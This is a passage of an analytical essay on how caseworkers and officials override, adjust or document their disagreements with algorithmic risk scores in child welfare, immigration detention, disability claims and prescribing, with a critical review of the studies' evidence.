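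The other 24 let the score stand. Thirteen were glad to, because they thought the form protected families from a caseworker's personal feelings and relieved caseworkers of some responsibility. The remaining 11 distrusted the form but believed they had no choice, so they sometimes treated families more severely than they thought right. One of them described a mother of four who had survived childhood sexual abuse and a violent marriage, and had a child with serious mental health problems. The caseworker wanted to offer voluntary help, but because the score was high, she put the mother, who worked with children, on the register.

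Some caseworkers who complied also rechecked a form when the score surprised them. One checked her answers three times. Another looked for a wrongly clicked button after a father scored high because of his new wife's history with the agency. Both were looking for a mistake and accepted the score when they found none, whereas Matt reread his forms to find an answer he could change. But caseworkers who recheck only surprising scores, like the Douglas County teams who questioned only the scores they disliked, will miss mistakes that produce the score they expected.

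### Who altered the form, and why

The caseworkers who adjusted answers tended to be white men or experienced staff, while those who complied tended to be newer, or women from ethnic minorities. Bosk suggests that people with less standing at work expect closer scrutiny and use the form to prove their competence or to protect themselves from accusations of bias. That is plausible, but the pattern is based on very few people. Only six of the interviewees in State A were white men, and one of them, in his first year, welcomed the form. Experience might also matter because it takes practice to know which answer will change the total.

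In *The goldilocks problem*, Bosk and Feely (2020) attribute the difference between the two states more to policy and the form itself than to individual caseworkers. The developers intended caseworkers to combine the score with their professional judgement but gave very little guidance on what to do when the two conflicted, so each state had to decide for itself. In State A, the score prevailed unless the caseworker wanted a higher one.

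Under that rule, caseworkers could lower a score only by changing an answer. *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a university news report on the study in UConn Today, says some also changed answers to raise scores. They probably did so because the official way to raise a score required a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while changing an answer required neither. Elsewhere, caseworkers in Illinois inflated risk scores to obtain services for their clients, according to research from 2000 by Lyle and Graham that Bosk cites.

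In *The Goldilocks Problem*, a conference paper on the same interviews, Bosk (2017) judged State A's approach largely effective at standardising procedures. It did standardise what happened after scoring, since a high score led to the register regardless of the caseworker. But the score itself could depend on who had filled in the form.

In State B, caseworkers also had to complete the risk assessment, but the rules didn't specify what to do with the result. Caseworkers were supposed to weigh all the facts with a supervisor. Most of the staff Bosk interviewed there said the score had little or no effect on their decisions. They filled in the form near the end of a case, partly because they couldn't sign off in the computer system without it. One supervisor said it sometimes seemed that caseworkers completed the forms only because they were due.

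Caseworkers in State B had little reason to alter an answer because the rule there was loose, whereas State A's strict rule gave caseworkers a motive to keep disagreements out of the record. One State B investigator estimated that about half the families on her caseload had low scores even though the agency was staying involved. Anyone who opened those files could have seen the disagreement, but supervisors rarely raised it and the rule didn't make anyone think about it.

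The form counted for little in State B partly because of the rules, but also because caseworkers could consult medical, legal and psychological specialists about difficult cases and had so many other forms to complete. A few still found the score useful. Bosk watched a manager send two investigators back to the risk assessment when they could not decide whether to open a complex case.

### Keeping a family away from the score

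Caseworkers who would not alter an answer had other ways to influence the result. In State A, the score has consequences only if the caseworker first confirms maltreatment, and that decision depends on the evidence, not the form. Caseworkers normally had 30 days to investigate, and some who said they had no discretion over the score used this time to keep it from having consequences.

One of these workers described a mother living with two children, one disabled, in a trailer home with rubbish stacked five feet high. The worker admitted that she should have confirmed neglect, but the children had nowhere else to go. With her supervisor's permission, she kept the investigation open for six months, brought in a dumpster and helped to clear the home herself. Bosk infers that completing the form at the start would probably have led to the children's removal.

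The clean-up helped the children more than changing an answer would have, because it removed the hazard. A form completed afterward could also have been truthful. But the official outcome was that nobody had confirmed neglect, and a later caseworker who saw only that outcome would underestimate how bad conditions had been.

The score could also influence decisions more than the rules allowed. Another caseworker did not want to open a case on an overwhelmed mother whose score was high. The caseworker's supervisor went through the answers with her, found them correct and told her, "you have to rely on your system". Under state policy, only evidence of maltreatment was supposed to determine whether to open a case. The supervisor also cited the mother's statement that she was overwhelmed, but the supervisor and the caseworker both treated the score as if it settled the question.

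### Queensland and Wisconsin

In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2010), Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys found much the same habit among child-protection staff in Queensland, Australia, as in State B. Queensland had adopted SDM to make decisions more consistent, but staff generally made their decisions first and completed the forms afterwards, treating them as an agency requirement rather than an aid to deciding.

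A caseworker can complete the form after making a decision, answer every item truthfully and find that the score agrees. But by then the caseworker knows which score would be convenient, and items such as "views the incident less seriously than the department" leave plenty of room for interpretation. The late form also misleads readers about how the decision was made, because they will assume that the caseworker consulted the score before acting.

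In Wisconsin, caseworkers had a reason to adjust scores that was unrelated to predicting harm, because the state uses the scores to help calculate how much foster parents receive. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues drew on Lipsky's idea of discretion for their framework for public-sector algorithms, and based it on eight months of fieldwork at a Wisconsin child-welfare agency that served about 900 families and 1,300 children. Caseworkers there used the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment to rate a child's difficulties item by item from 0 to 3. Clinicians developed this kind of assessment to plan care.

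Good foster parents are hard to find, and they are paid more when a child's needs are rated higher. To secure adequate payments, caseworkers learned to rate children's needs higher than they otherwise would have. The formula also creates a perverse incentive when a child gets better, because an honest rating can cut the foster parents' income. A caseworker who keeps the old rating may save a placement that is helping the child, but the file then describes a child who has made no progress. Anyone who later uses the file to plan treatment will be misinformed about the child's needs.

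Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, draw on two years of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency. They use the term "repair work" for the extra work caseworkers have to do when an algorithm disrupts an agency's procedures. If a new rating lowers the foster parents' payment and they threaten to give up the child, the caseworker has to calm them, find the money elsewhere or look for another home. The caseworker can avoid this work by inflating the rating. Some adjusted scores may therefore reflect a lack of time more than a considered objection to the tool.

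### Changing the tool instead of the answers

An organisation can also remove disagreements by changing how its tool turns answers into recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. The tool rated how likely a person was to endanger the public or abscond, and recommended whether to detain or release them while their immigration case continued. Officers could override the recommendation.

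*Manipulating Risk* (2020), by Kate Evans and Robert Koulish, examines several years of the tool's records. Officers often detained people whom the tool recommended releasing, and ICE then revised the tool so that it recommended release less often. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation altogether in 2017. According to figures the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of people rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 percent over roughly the next two years.

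Before these changes, an officer who detained a low-risk person against the tool's advice left an override in the record. Afterwards, the same decision counted as agreement, and an officer had to depart from the recommendation to release the person. An auditor who looked only at override rates could have concluded that the tool had improved or that officers had learned to trust it.

Agencies should revise a tool when overrides expose its faults, and a pattern of overrides in one direction is a good reason to investigate. But the pattern doesn't show that the officers were right. Showing that would require evidence that people like those they detained tend to abscond or commit crimes when released. Detaining people can't provide that evidence, because people in custody can't abscond. ICE could have checked what happened to people with similar ratings whom other officers had released. Without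 such a check, fitting the tool to officers' decisions only makes it reproduce them.

### Correcting a bad score or corrupting the data

William defended his changes on moral grounds, telling Bosk that the form affected people's lives and that he wanted the result to reflect what he had observed. Some of the faults that caseworkers in State A found in the form were real. It counted earlier complaints against a family even when investigators had found nothing wrong, so a feuding neighbour or ex-partner could raise a parent's score, as in Allegheny County. Unfounded complaints might still help to predict later reports, but partly because the same person will probably complain again.

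Other objections were weaker. One caseworker complained that the form counted domestic violence twice against families, since it appeared on both lists. But according to Bosk, only the higher of the two totals counts, and the two are never added together. Caseworkers who "corrected" for double counting would therefore have made the score too low.

A better argument concerns how State A used the score. The form estimates whether maltreatment will happen again, while the register penalises people for what has already happened. A caseworker can accept that a mother's violent marriage and childhood abuse raise the risk to her children, and still think it wrong for her to lose a job because of that history. But once a caseworker had confirmed maltreatment, State A let nobody separate the penalty from the estimate, so the caseworker could spare the mother the penalty only by lowering the estimate.

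None of this shows that caseworkers who changed answers made better decisions. Bosk cites more than 100 studies in which statistical methods outperformed unaided professional judgement, and a study by Duncan Lindsey in which child-welfare workers given the same case agreed on what to do only 25 percent of the time. William disagreed with 60 percent of his scores, which could mean that either he or the form was very often wrong.

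Altered answers also stay in the case record after the decision they were meant to influence. If a caseworker falsely records that a parent has no drinking problem to keep them off the register, the next caseworker may not ask about drinking. A careful reader might notice that the form contradicts the case notes, as happened with Washington State's risk form, but only if the notes are more candid.

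Families also lose the equal treatment the form is supposed to give them. Two parents with identical histories can fall on different sides of the threshold because one parent's caseworker was willing to change an answer. The changed answer will make their circumstances look different in the records, so neither a supervisor nor the parent on the register will have reason to question the result. *Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (Scherz, 2011) similarly argues that the apparent technical regularity of risk tools in American child protection hid an unresolved conflict between protecting children and keeping families together. An open override would at least let a supervisor see which aim the caseworker had put first.

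Adjusted answers can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, the first answers put 400 at high risk and 600 at lower risk. Within two years, 120 of the high-risk families (30 percent) and 60 of the others (10 percent) maltreat a child again. If caseworkers had changed the answers to move 100 of the high-risk families into the lower-risk group, and only 10 of those 100 were among the repeat cases, the records would show a repeat rate of 37 percent for the 300 families still rated high risk and 10 percent for the other 700. This assumes that the change in category has no effect on the families' behaviour. The tool would seem to separate families better, but the improvement would come from the caseworkers' choice of which families to move.

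If caseworkers choose badly, and 40 of the 100 families maltreat a child again, the rates become 27 and 14 percent, and the tool looks worse than it is. Either way, the records contain no overrides, so an evaluator can't separate the tool's performance from the caseworkers'. A developer who later uses these records to revise the points will be fitting the new points to answers that caseworkers chose because of the old ones.

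## What the written notes show

A caseworker who changes a checklist answer hides the disagreement, but many agencies also keep free-text notes in which staff describe the family and explain their decision. The most direct evidence on how a risk score affects these notes comes from Grimon and Mills's trial in the unnamed Colorado county. Teams could see the scores of only a randomly selected group of families, so the researchers could compare notes written with and without a score for otherwise similar families.

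### The trial and its results

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five people met to review new reports. One member usually looked up information while another typed the main points into a shared document. Someone looked up the score for every report, but the screen showed it only if the household was in the group with access. A child stayed in the same group on any later report. The note-taker usually wrote down the scores, or "No Score" if none appeared.

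Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions. They combined six counts into a "harm index": high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits linked to drugs or alcohol, confirmed maltreatment, and assault or self-harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.046, meaning that if access had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 4.6% of the time. Children whom the authorities removed from home during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than other children.

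Admissions with an injury fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13. This estimate is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068 and a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The researchers had chosen the six hospital measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results, though a simple count of separate visits gives a p-value of 0.10. The researchers found no clear effect on later reports or removals, whereas *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found fewer later reports in Northampton County.

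Teams screened in about 30 percent of children for investigation whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. But teams that could see the score seem to have chosen better, because the children whose reports they closed later came to less harm. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports were closed, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams could not see the score and about 0.1 above it when they could (p = 0.07 for the difference). If the difference is real, teams that saw a score of 20 were better at picking out the children who could safely go without an investigation.

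Access may also have reduced unequal treatment. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access investigated Black children at a rate 43 percentage points higher than other children in the main regression. With access, the gap was about 2 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

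Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a long family history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or whose notes expressed uncertainty. Checking the tool might also have reminded teams to think about history, whatever score appeared. For 11 percent of the children in the group with access, a team tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable. These children fared no better than those in the control group, which counts slightly against the reminder theory, but the comparison was too small to settle it.

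### Comparing the notes

If the score redirected teams' attention, their notes should differ. Grimon and Mills looked for differences first with a model that grouped the notes by topic and then with lists of words.

The researchers ran the topic model, BERTopic, on notes from about 11,000 reports. It turned each note into a long list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings had similar lists. It then compressed these lists and sorted the notes into clusters, which gave 131 topics. The researchers gave the model some professional terms to start from, because the notes are full of jargon and abbreviations.

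Next they tested whether they could tell from the topics which teams had seen a score. They split 2,668 notes from the trial into three parts, fitted a model on two and tested it on the third, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. The area under the curve, which measures ranking accuracy, was about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With this many notes the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

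Some of the model's ability to tell the two groups of notes apart might come from how scores were recorded rather than from the discussion. Notes written with access often contained a score, and the others often contained the words "No Score". Grimon and Mills do not mention removing these entries before running the model. The low figure suggests that the topics mostly did not capture them, since a model that used them could have separated the groups easily.

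The researchers also report an F-statistic of 77 from a regression of access on "the selected topics", which looks like much stronger evidence. For an ordinary regression with k topics and n notes, the share of the variation in access that the topics explain is

kF / (kF + n − k − 1)

With all 131 topics and 2,668 notes, this would be about 80 percent, which is incompatible with a model that predicts barely better than chance. Presumably the regression used only a few topics, or the statistic was calculated differently. The area under the curve is the better guide because it comes from notes that were not used to train the prediction model.

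Topics from such a model are hard to interpret, so Grimon and Mills also drew up two lists of words that the tool might make more common. One list concerned family structure, with words such as "sibling", "older child" and "custody", because the tool displayed a score for every child on the report. The other concerned time, including "prior", "history", "immediate", "new", "current" and "sober", because the tool also relied on family history.

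| Did the note contain… | Without access | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a word about family structure? | 59.2% | +4.1 points | 0.059 |
| a word about time? | 65.1% | +4.3 points | 0.039 |

Access therefore added one of these words to roughly 4 notes in every 100. The increase in time words appeared in notes about children with scores in the top three-fifths. This fits the researchers' explanation, because these children tend to have more history to discuss.

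About half of the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear" or "unknown", and access to the score did not change that. Discussions averaged 20 minutes, and the estimated effect of access was a reduction of about one minute, well within the range of chance. If seeing a score led teams to reopen difficult questions, it did not usually make them record more doubt or talk for longer.

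### The missing measure of length

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish their plans for experiments, lists among its primary outcomes the number of characters that teams typed in total, in the discussion section, and about the family's child-welfare history. These counts would have been very useful here. The researchers wanted to use them to measure how much attention teams gave to each part of a report.

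These counts could help distinguish between explanations. If the score saved teams the work of summarising history, the history section might shrink while the discussion section grew. If teams wrote to protect themselves, notes might grow mainly where a team closed a report with a high score. But the February 2026 version of the article gives no results for any of the three counts. Its appendix on departures from the plan covers mistakes in the randomisation and changes to the hospital measures, but not this omission.

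The results on note length may be missing because a program had replaced names and some other words with asterisks before the researchers received the notes, although this would hardly prevent them from estimating length. Without the results, nobody outside the project can tell whether access made notes longer, shorter or neither.

The word lists also differ from what the researchers had planned. In September 2022, while preparing to receive the text of the notes, they added to the registry entry that they were particularly interested in the severity of the current allegation, for example in words suggesting a child might be injured. The article instead reports on words about family structure and time. The time list includes a few words about urgency, such as "emergency", but none about injuries.

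The increases are best treated as a hypothesis for another county to test. The two lists have a sensible connection to the tool, and researchers often learn what to look for only after seeing the data, but someone free to choose among many lists will find some that differ between the groups by chance. Even a standard correction for testing just two lists would require a p-value below 0.025 for each, and neither p-value is that low.

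### Access and disagreement

Judging by the notes, access to a score probably shifted what some teams wrote about. The notes provide much weaker evidence about disagreement, because the averages combine teams whose score contradicted their view with many whose score matched it or fell in the middle of the scale. Teams in this county also saw the score before deliberating, so the notes seldom show what a team would have decided without it.

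Only one of the six example notes in Grimon and Mills includes scores, which were 8, 2 and 1. The team noted that the family had used a crisis centre and that there were no marks or bruises, and it closed the report. Closing a report is consistent with a low score, so the team had nothing to explain. Another note is a single sentence about a caregiver's arrest for drunk driving after a crash with an unrestrained child in the car, which also needs little explanation.

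Opposite responses can also raise the same word count. Douglas County teams made excuses for high scores, saying for example that earlier concerns were "from the past" or that parents had "been sober for two weeks". If a note-taker had written these remarks down, both would have counted as attention to time. So would a note that a team had reread a prior investigation and found that the same injury had happened before. More time words could therefore mean more reflection, more rationalisation or both.

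It is just as hard to count how often teams wrote something to protect themselves. "Reviewed prior history" would be classed as attention to time whether the team had spent ten minutes on the history or added the phrase in case a supervisor looked.

The county's notes could support a better test. The developers calculated scores for families in both groups but hid half of them, so researchers could compare notes written with and without access to the score on closed reports that scored 19 or 20. Human readers who did not know the later outcomes could judge whether each note contained a specific fact about the family that bore on the score. Teams normally wrote the score before their reasoning, so readers could also look for facts that appeared only after the score, though a note-taker might have edited the earlier text.

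Even this comparison would be flawed because the two sets of closed reports would involve somewhat different families, since access changed which reports teams closed. Comparing the notes on all high-scoring reports, closed or not, would avoid this problem but mix overrides with agreements.

### When the form and the notes conflict

A study from Washington State shows why it can be difficult to work out what a caseworker really thought by comparing the score with the notes. Caseworkers there rated a family's risk factors from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and also wrote notes about the family. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared the ratings with the notes in 2,000 cases from an earlier project, whose researchers had converted the notes into numerical codes.

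The researchers counted two kinds of mismatch between the notes and the form. In one, the notes described a risk that the caseworker had marked "No Risk" on the form. In the other, the notes explicitly mentioned no risk, but the caseworker had rated it moderate or higher.

| Risk factor | Notes describe a risk, form has none | Notes describe no risk, form has one |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
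| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column of figures gives shares of the cases where the notes described a risk, and the second gives shares of the cases where they described none. Caseworkers marked no risk on the form in nearly a third of the cases where their own notes described an unsafe home, so someone who saw only the form would have missed the problem.

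Saxena and colleagues call the mismatches false negatives and false positives, but caution that these figures do not measure the form's accuracy. The same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes, and either document could be wrong. Both could also be right if, for example, the caseworker recorded on the form that someone had sexually abused a child and explained in the notes that the child was now safe because the mother had acted to protect him. Caseworkers may also have written the two at different times, or remembered different things while writing each.

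Some of the figures may rest on very few cases. In 25 percent of cases, the notes contained medical evidence of sexual abuse that the form lacked, but the researchers do not give the counts, so this could be a single case out of four. People on the earlier project had also decided how to code each note, so some mismatches could come from their coding rather than from the caseworkers.

The study shows that one person can leave two conflicting descriptions of a family in the same case record. It did not examine what caseworkers did when a score contradicted them, so it cannot show whether the mismatches were defensive. An auditor who finds a conflict has reason to ask about it, but should not assume the notes contain the caseworker's true opinion.

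The form also contained a good deal of opinion. A parent's lack of cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Caseworkers judged both cooperation and overall risk, so a poor relationship with a parent could have affected both ratings. A parent who disputed the caseworker's account might look riskier on the form, and a later reader could mistake the ratings for independent support for the notes.

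### When the form supplies the reasoning

In Washington, caseworkers wrote their notes separately from the form, but the US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a system that produces the explanation from the answers. Staff who decide whether people qualify for disability benefits use this system, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports in *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) that eCAT documents the examiner's analysis and is meant to ensure that the examiner considers every relevant policy. It produces a Disability Determination Explanation, which sets out the grounds for allowing or denying the claim.

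eCAT shapes the reasons that examiners write. Regulations set out five questions for these decisions, including whether the applicant is working, how severe the impairment is and whether the person could do other work. eCAT presents these questions on a series of screens with required fields. It does not predict anything, so examiners do not disagree with it in the way that a screener disagrees with a risk score.

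This makes an examiner less likely to skip a question and lets an applicant who appeals see how the agency answered each one. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found the tool generally useful for documenting the analysis of claims.

The data scientist Eli Talbert is more worried about what the tool leaves out. Talbert (2026) points out in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the explanation becomes a key part of the record judges review. If the law permits an argument but the screens make it hard to enter, the argument will not appear in the record. A judge then could not tell whether the examiner had rejected it, overlooked it or found nowhere to put it.

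Talbert's example is a change that came with version 9.0 of the tool, when the agency reconfigured it so that examiners could not inadvertently decide a case under rule 204.00 of its medical-vocational guidelines. He objects that the agency changed how the regulation worked in practice without amending the regulation itself. But the change may have only prevented a common mistake, and he does not show that it led examiners to deny valid claims. His article is an argument about administrative law and has no data on how examiners think.

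The tool partly determines how complete an explanation is, which makes an examiner's reasoning harder to judge. A careful examiner and a hurried one could produce documents with the same headings in the same order. The evidence they cite under each heading would reveal more about their reasoning than the fact that they filled in every field.

### How informative are mandatory reasons?

An agency can require staff to enter a reason, as the Home Office does when an official rejects one of IPIC's recommendations, but it cannot easily ensure that the reason is useful. Hospitals collect similar explanations on a much larger scale. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously, hospital software often displays a warning and asks for a reason before the doctor can continue.

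In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007), Amy Grizzle and colleagues examined about 292,000 dismissed warnings from six US medical centres for military veterans. Prescribers had to enter a reason to dismiss the most serious warnings, yet the researchers classed 53 percent of the responses as "no reason provided", presumably because the software accepted almost anything typed in the box. Only 20 percent of the reasons for dismissing these serious warnings would have helped a pharmacist check whether the prescription was safe.

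The result does not mean that most of the prescriptions were dangerous. A common reason, that the patient was already taking both drugs, may be a good one. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know why a combination is safe and see no point in recording the explanation. The quality of the recorded reason can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the decision.

Caseworkers may well write better explanations than these prescribers did. Doctors can face many warnings a day, a large share of them irrelevant, while a screening team might spend 20 minutes on a family and only occasionally see a very high score. A supervisor may also have to approve the team's decision. But in both settings, people put little effort into explanations they doubt anyone will read, and staff in Allegheny County had such doubts. An agency could check how informative its staff's reasons are by asking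 supervisors to sort a sample of them, as Grizzle's team did.

### When software drafts the note

Some councils in England and Scotland now use software that records a social worker's conversation with a client, transcribes it and drafts a note. For *Scribe and Prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers who use such tools. They valued the time the tools saved. But one described a summary that indicated suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. Interviews can't show how common such errors are, but the social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked the drafts.

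These tools mostly summarise conversations with clients, and the institute did not study explanations for overriding a risk score. But the same software could write such explanations if a caseworker entered "score 19, screen out" and asked for a justification based on the file.

This would weaken some of the clues that readers rely on. A specific detail about the family currently suggests that somebody looked at the file, but software can pick out details in seconds, even ones the caseworker never read. It can also find facts to support a decision the caseworker has already made. Length and fluency would be even weaker clues than they are now.

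Drafting software would also change the incentives that one-sided forms create. If software wrote the reason for an override, officials would have less cause to accept a bad recommendation just to avoid the paperwork. But they would lose the few minutes of writing in which they might have checked the file and had second thoughts.

A recording of the meeting could be more useful because it could preserve the team's first opinion, when the score appeared and what people said next, which note-takers often leave out. Much would depend on whether the agency kept the transcript, since a summary might give only the final decision and the reasons for it and omit the argument that came before.

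Agencies are also experimenting with software that reads notes. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families involved for too long. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1, to find notes that mentioned a family's progress towards its service-plan goals. The tools could help to signal progress or a lack of it, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where staff would most have wanted help.

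Judging whether an override note shows real thought seems closer to the task the software failed at. An agency auditing thousands of notes with the software could probably check whether each one contained a reason, but would have more trouble judging whether the reason was good. If staff also used software to draft the notes, the drafts would tend to contain whatever phrases the audit looked for.

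### Two notes on the same decision

The following notes are invented. In both, a team has closed a report that a seven-year-old boy was alone after school, despite a score of 19. The first is reflective:

> Score 19. Before score: screen out. Reread 2023 and 2024 assessments. Both concerned stepfather's violence. Called school 10:40. Stepfather moved out in March, grandmother now collects boy most days, no injuries seen. Not known whether stepfather visits. Would investigate if he does. Screen out.

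The second is defensive:

> Score 19 reviewed and considered in line with procedure. Tool does not reflect current allegation. Team discussed history and all available information. Allegation does not meet criteria. Supervisor consulted and in agreement. Screen out.

| Statement | What a reader could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Before score: screen out" | An earlier saved version of the note, if there is one | How firmly the team held that view |
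| "Reread 2023 and 2024 assessments" | Whether someone opened the files after the score appeared, and what the files contain | How carefully the team read them |
| "Called school 10:40" | The phone record, and the school's own account | Whether the team would have called anyway |
| "Score 19 reviewed and considered" | Whether someone opened the score | Whether anyone considered it |
| "Tool does not reflect current allegation" | The list of the tool's inputs | Why this allegation should make the boy safer than his score suggests |
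| "Supervisor consulted and in agreement" | The supervisor's approval | What the supervisor knew about the family |

A supervisor can also challenge the first note. The team admits that it doesn't know whether the stepfather visits, and a supervisor might reasonably tell it to find out before closing the report. If he does visit and later hurts the boy, that admission could count against the team at an inquiry, so a worried caseworker has good reason to write the second note instead. Every sentence in the second note may be accurate, and the team behind it may have made the same phone call, but the sentences would be equally accurate for almost any other family with a score of 19.

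## Whether overrides make decisions better

Either of the two teams in those invented notes could have been right to close the report. To find out, the agency would need to know both what happened to the boy afterwards and what would have happened if an investigator had visited him. It can never observe the second, which researchers call the counterfactual outcome.

### The outcome nobody sees

An investigation can affect whether a child is removed from home. An investigator may discover neglect that no caller mentioned, and an agency will seldom ask a court to remove a child whose family it has never visited. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain how this distorts comparisons between staff and a tool that predicts removal. Suppose the tool recommends an investigation but staff close the report. If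 the child stays at home, the tool appears to have been wrong, but the child may have stayed there only because nobody investigated. Similarly, if an investigation leads to help and the child comes to no harm, the investigation looks unnecessary, even though the help may have prevented the harm.

Suppose a tool recommends investigating 100 families and staff close all 100 reports. Over the next two years, teachers, doctors or neighbours report 30 of the families again, and investigators visit those 30.

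| After the override | Families | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|
| New report, serious maltreatment confirmed | 12 | A child came to harm, but perhaps only after the override |
| New report, no serious maltreatment found | 18 | The child was probably safe at the time of the visit |
| No new report | 70 | Nothing |

If the 70 families nobody reported again are as dangerous as the 30 that were, 40 percent of the overrides left a child in danger (12 of 30). If all 70 are safe, the figure is 12 percent (12 of 100). The true figure could be anywhere from 12 percent to 82 percent, which would mean all 70 are dangerous, provided the investigators were right about the 30 families they visited.

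Visiting a random 20 of the 70 families would help. If investigators confirmed serious maltreatment in two of the 20, the best estimate would be seven among the 70, and so 19 among the original 100. The estimate would still be rough, because two out of 20 is compatible with anything from two to about 22 of the 70. An agency may also have no legal power to visit a family whose report it has closed.

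Even if we knew exactly how many of the children were in danger, we could not tell from that alone whether the overrides were mistakes. If 19 of the 100 children were in danger, following the tool would have meant 81 unnecessary investigations. Suppose again that missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, and that an investigation always protects a child in danger. If each unnecessary investigation counts as one unit of harm, the overrides led to 19 × 4 = 76 units and following the tool would have led to 81, so overriding was slightly better. If investigations protect only half of the children in danger, following the tool would have led to 81 + 9.5 × 4 = 119 units, and the case for overriding is much stronger.

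Researchers can partly get around this problem by using outcomes that the agency does not produce itself, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital records. They can also study situations in which it was almost random what staff saw on the screen or which official handled a case.

### Wrong scores on the screen

The technical fault in Allegheny County's tool accidentally created such a situation. Database queries about a family's history sometimes returned zero when the correct number was positive. The tool then used the wrong data to calculate a score, which was usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the correct records.

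Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with corrected ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Their choices seem to have been good. When staff investigated, the agency later offered services to more than half of the families with falsely low scores, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

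The researchers also looked at the flag for a "mandatory" screen-in. Staff investigated 66 percent of all the reports that carried the flag, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. (Cheng and colleagues, who counted children instead of reports and used the corrected scores, found that supervisors overrode the flag for 21 percent of flagged children.)

In 2022 the three researchers published a longer follow-up with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Their regression on 23,626 reports controlled for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right.

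This result is surprising because the ratio should have been about 1 if staff had ignored the score entirely, and lower if they had relied on it. A falsely low score is very unlikely to have made staff more willing to investigate, so these families must have differed in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that the fault did not affect families at random, and that the affected families may have been at higher risk than their corrected scores indicated.

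The corrected scores may also be part of the explanation. The researchers calculated them later, and by then the records might have named a different alleged perpetrator or contained new information about the adults. If some of that information came from investigations, the families whom staff investigated would tend to have higher corrected scores. The researchers think such changes had little effect.

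The evidence on falsely high scores is much thinner, because only 41 reports in the longer study carried the flag by mistake. If the earlier figure of 57 percent also comes from about 41 reports, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 42 to 72 percent, and the difference from 66 percent could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues also found signs that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely than no flag would have, and that the agency offered services to fewer of the families investigated as a result, but neither finding met their standard for statistical significance. The first of these findings is compatible with the 57 and 66 percent figures, because staff may have resisted mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still followed some of them.

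These studies are good evidence that the displayed score did not determine staff's decisions. They do not show that anyone spotted an error or rechecked the file because a score surprised them. A screener who formed a sound opinion before running the tool and never reconsidered it would have produced the same results. The studies therefore support the value of an independent first judgement more than the value of reconsidering it.

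### Screeners who never worked without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out that staff in their study had learned to read case records before there was a score. They wondered whether people hired later would be as good at making up for a wrong score.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova, tested this with Allegheny data starting in December 2016. Screeners counted as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards, and as junior if they had started after it arrived and had handled at least 300. Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that junior screeners were worse at compensating for the fault.

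This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that people can agree with a tool often and still depart from it when their other information conflicts with it. But a supervisor made the final decision on each report, and an experienced one may have caught some of what a junior screener missed. The junior screeners also worked alongside colleagues who remembered how to do the job without a score, so the results could be different in an office where nobody does.

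The senior screeners' decisions followed the scores less closely, but that isn't evidence of better judgement either. They were far more likely to send an investigator at any given score, so they overrode low scores more often and high scores less often. It is again unclear whether the additional investigations helped anyone, because we don't know what would have happened without them.

### The racial gap under staff and under the tool alone

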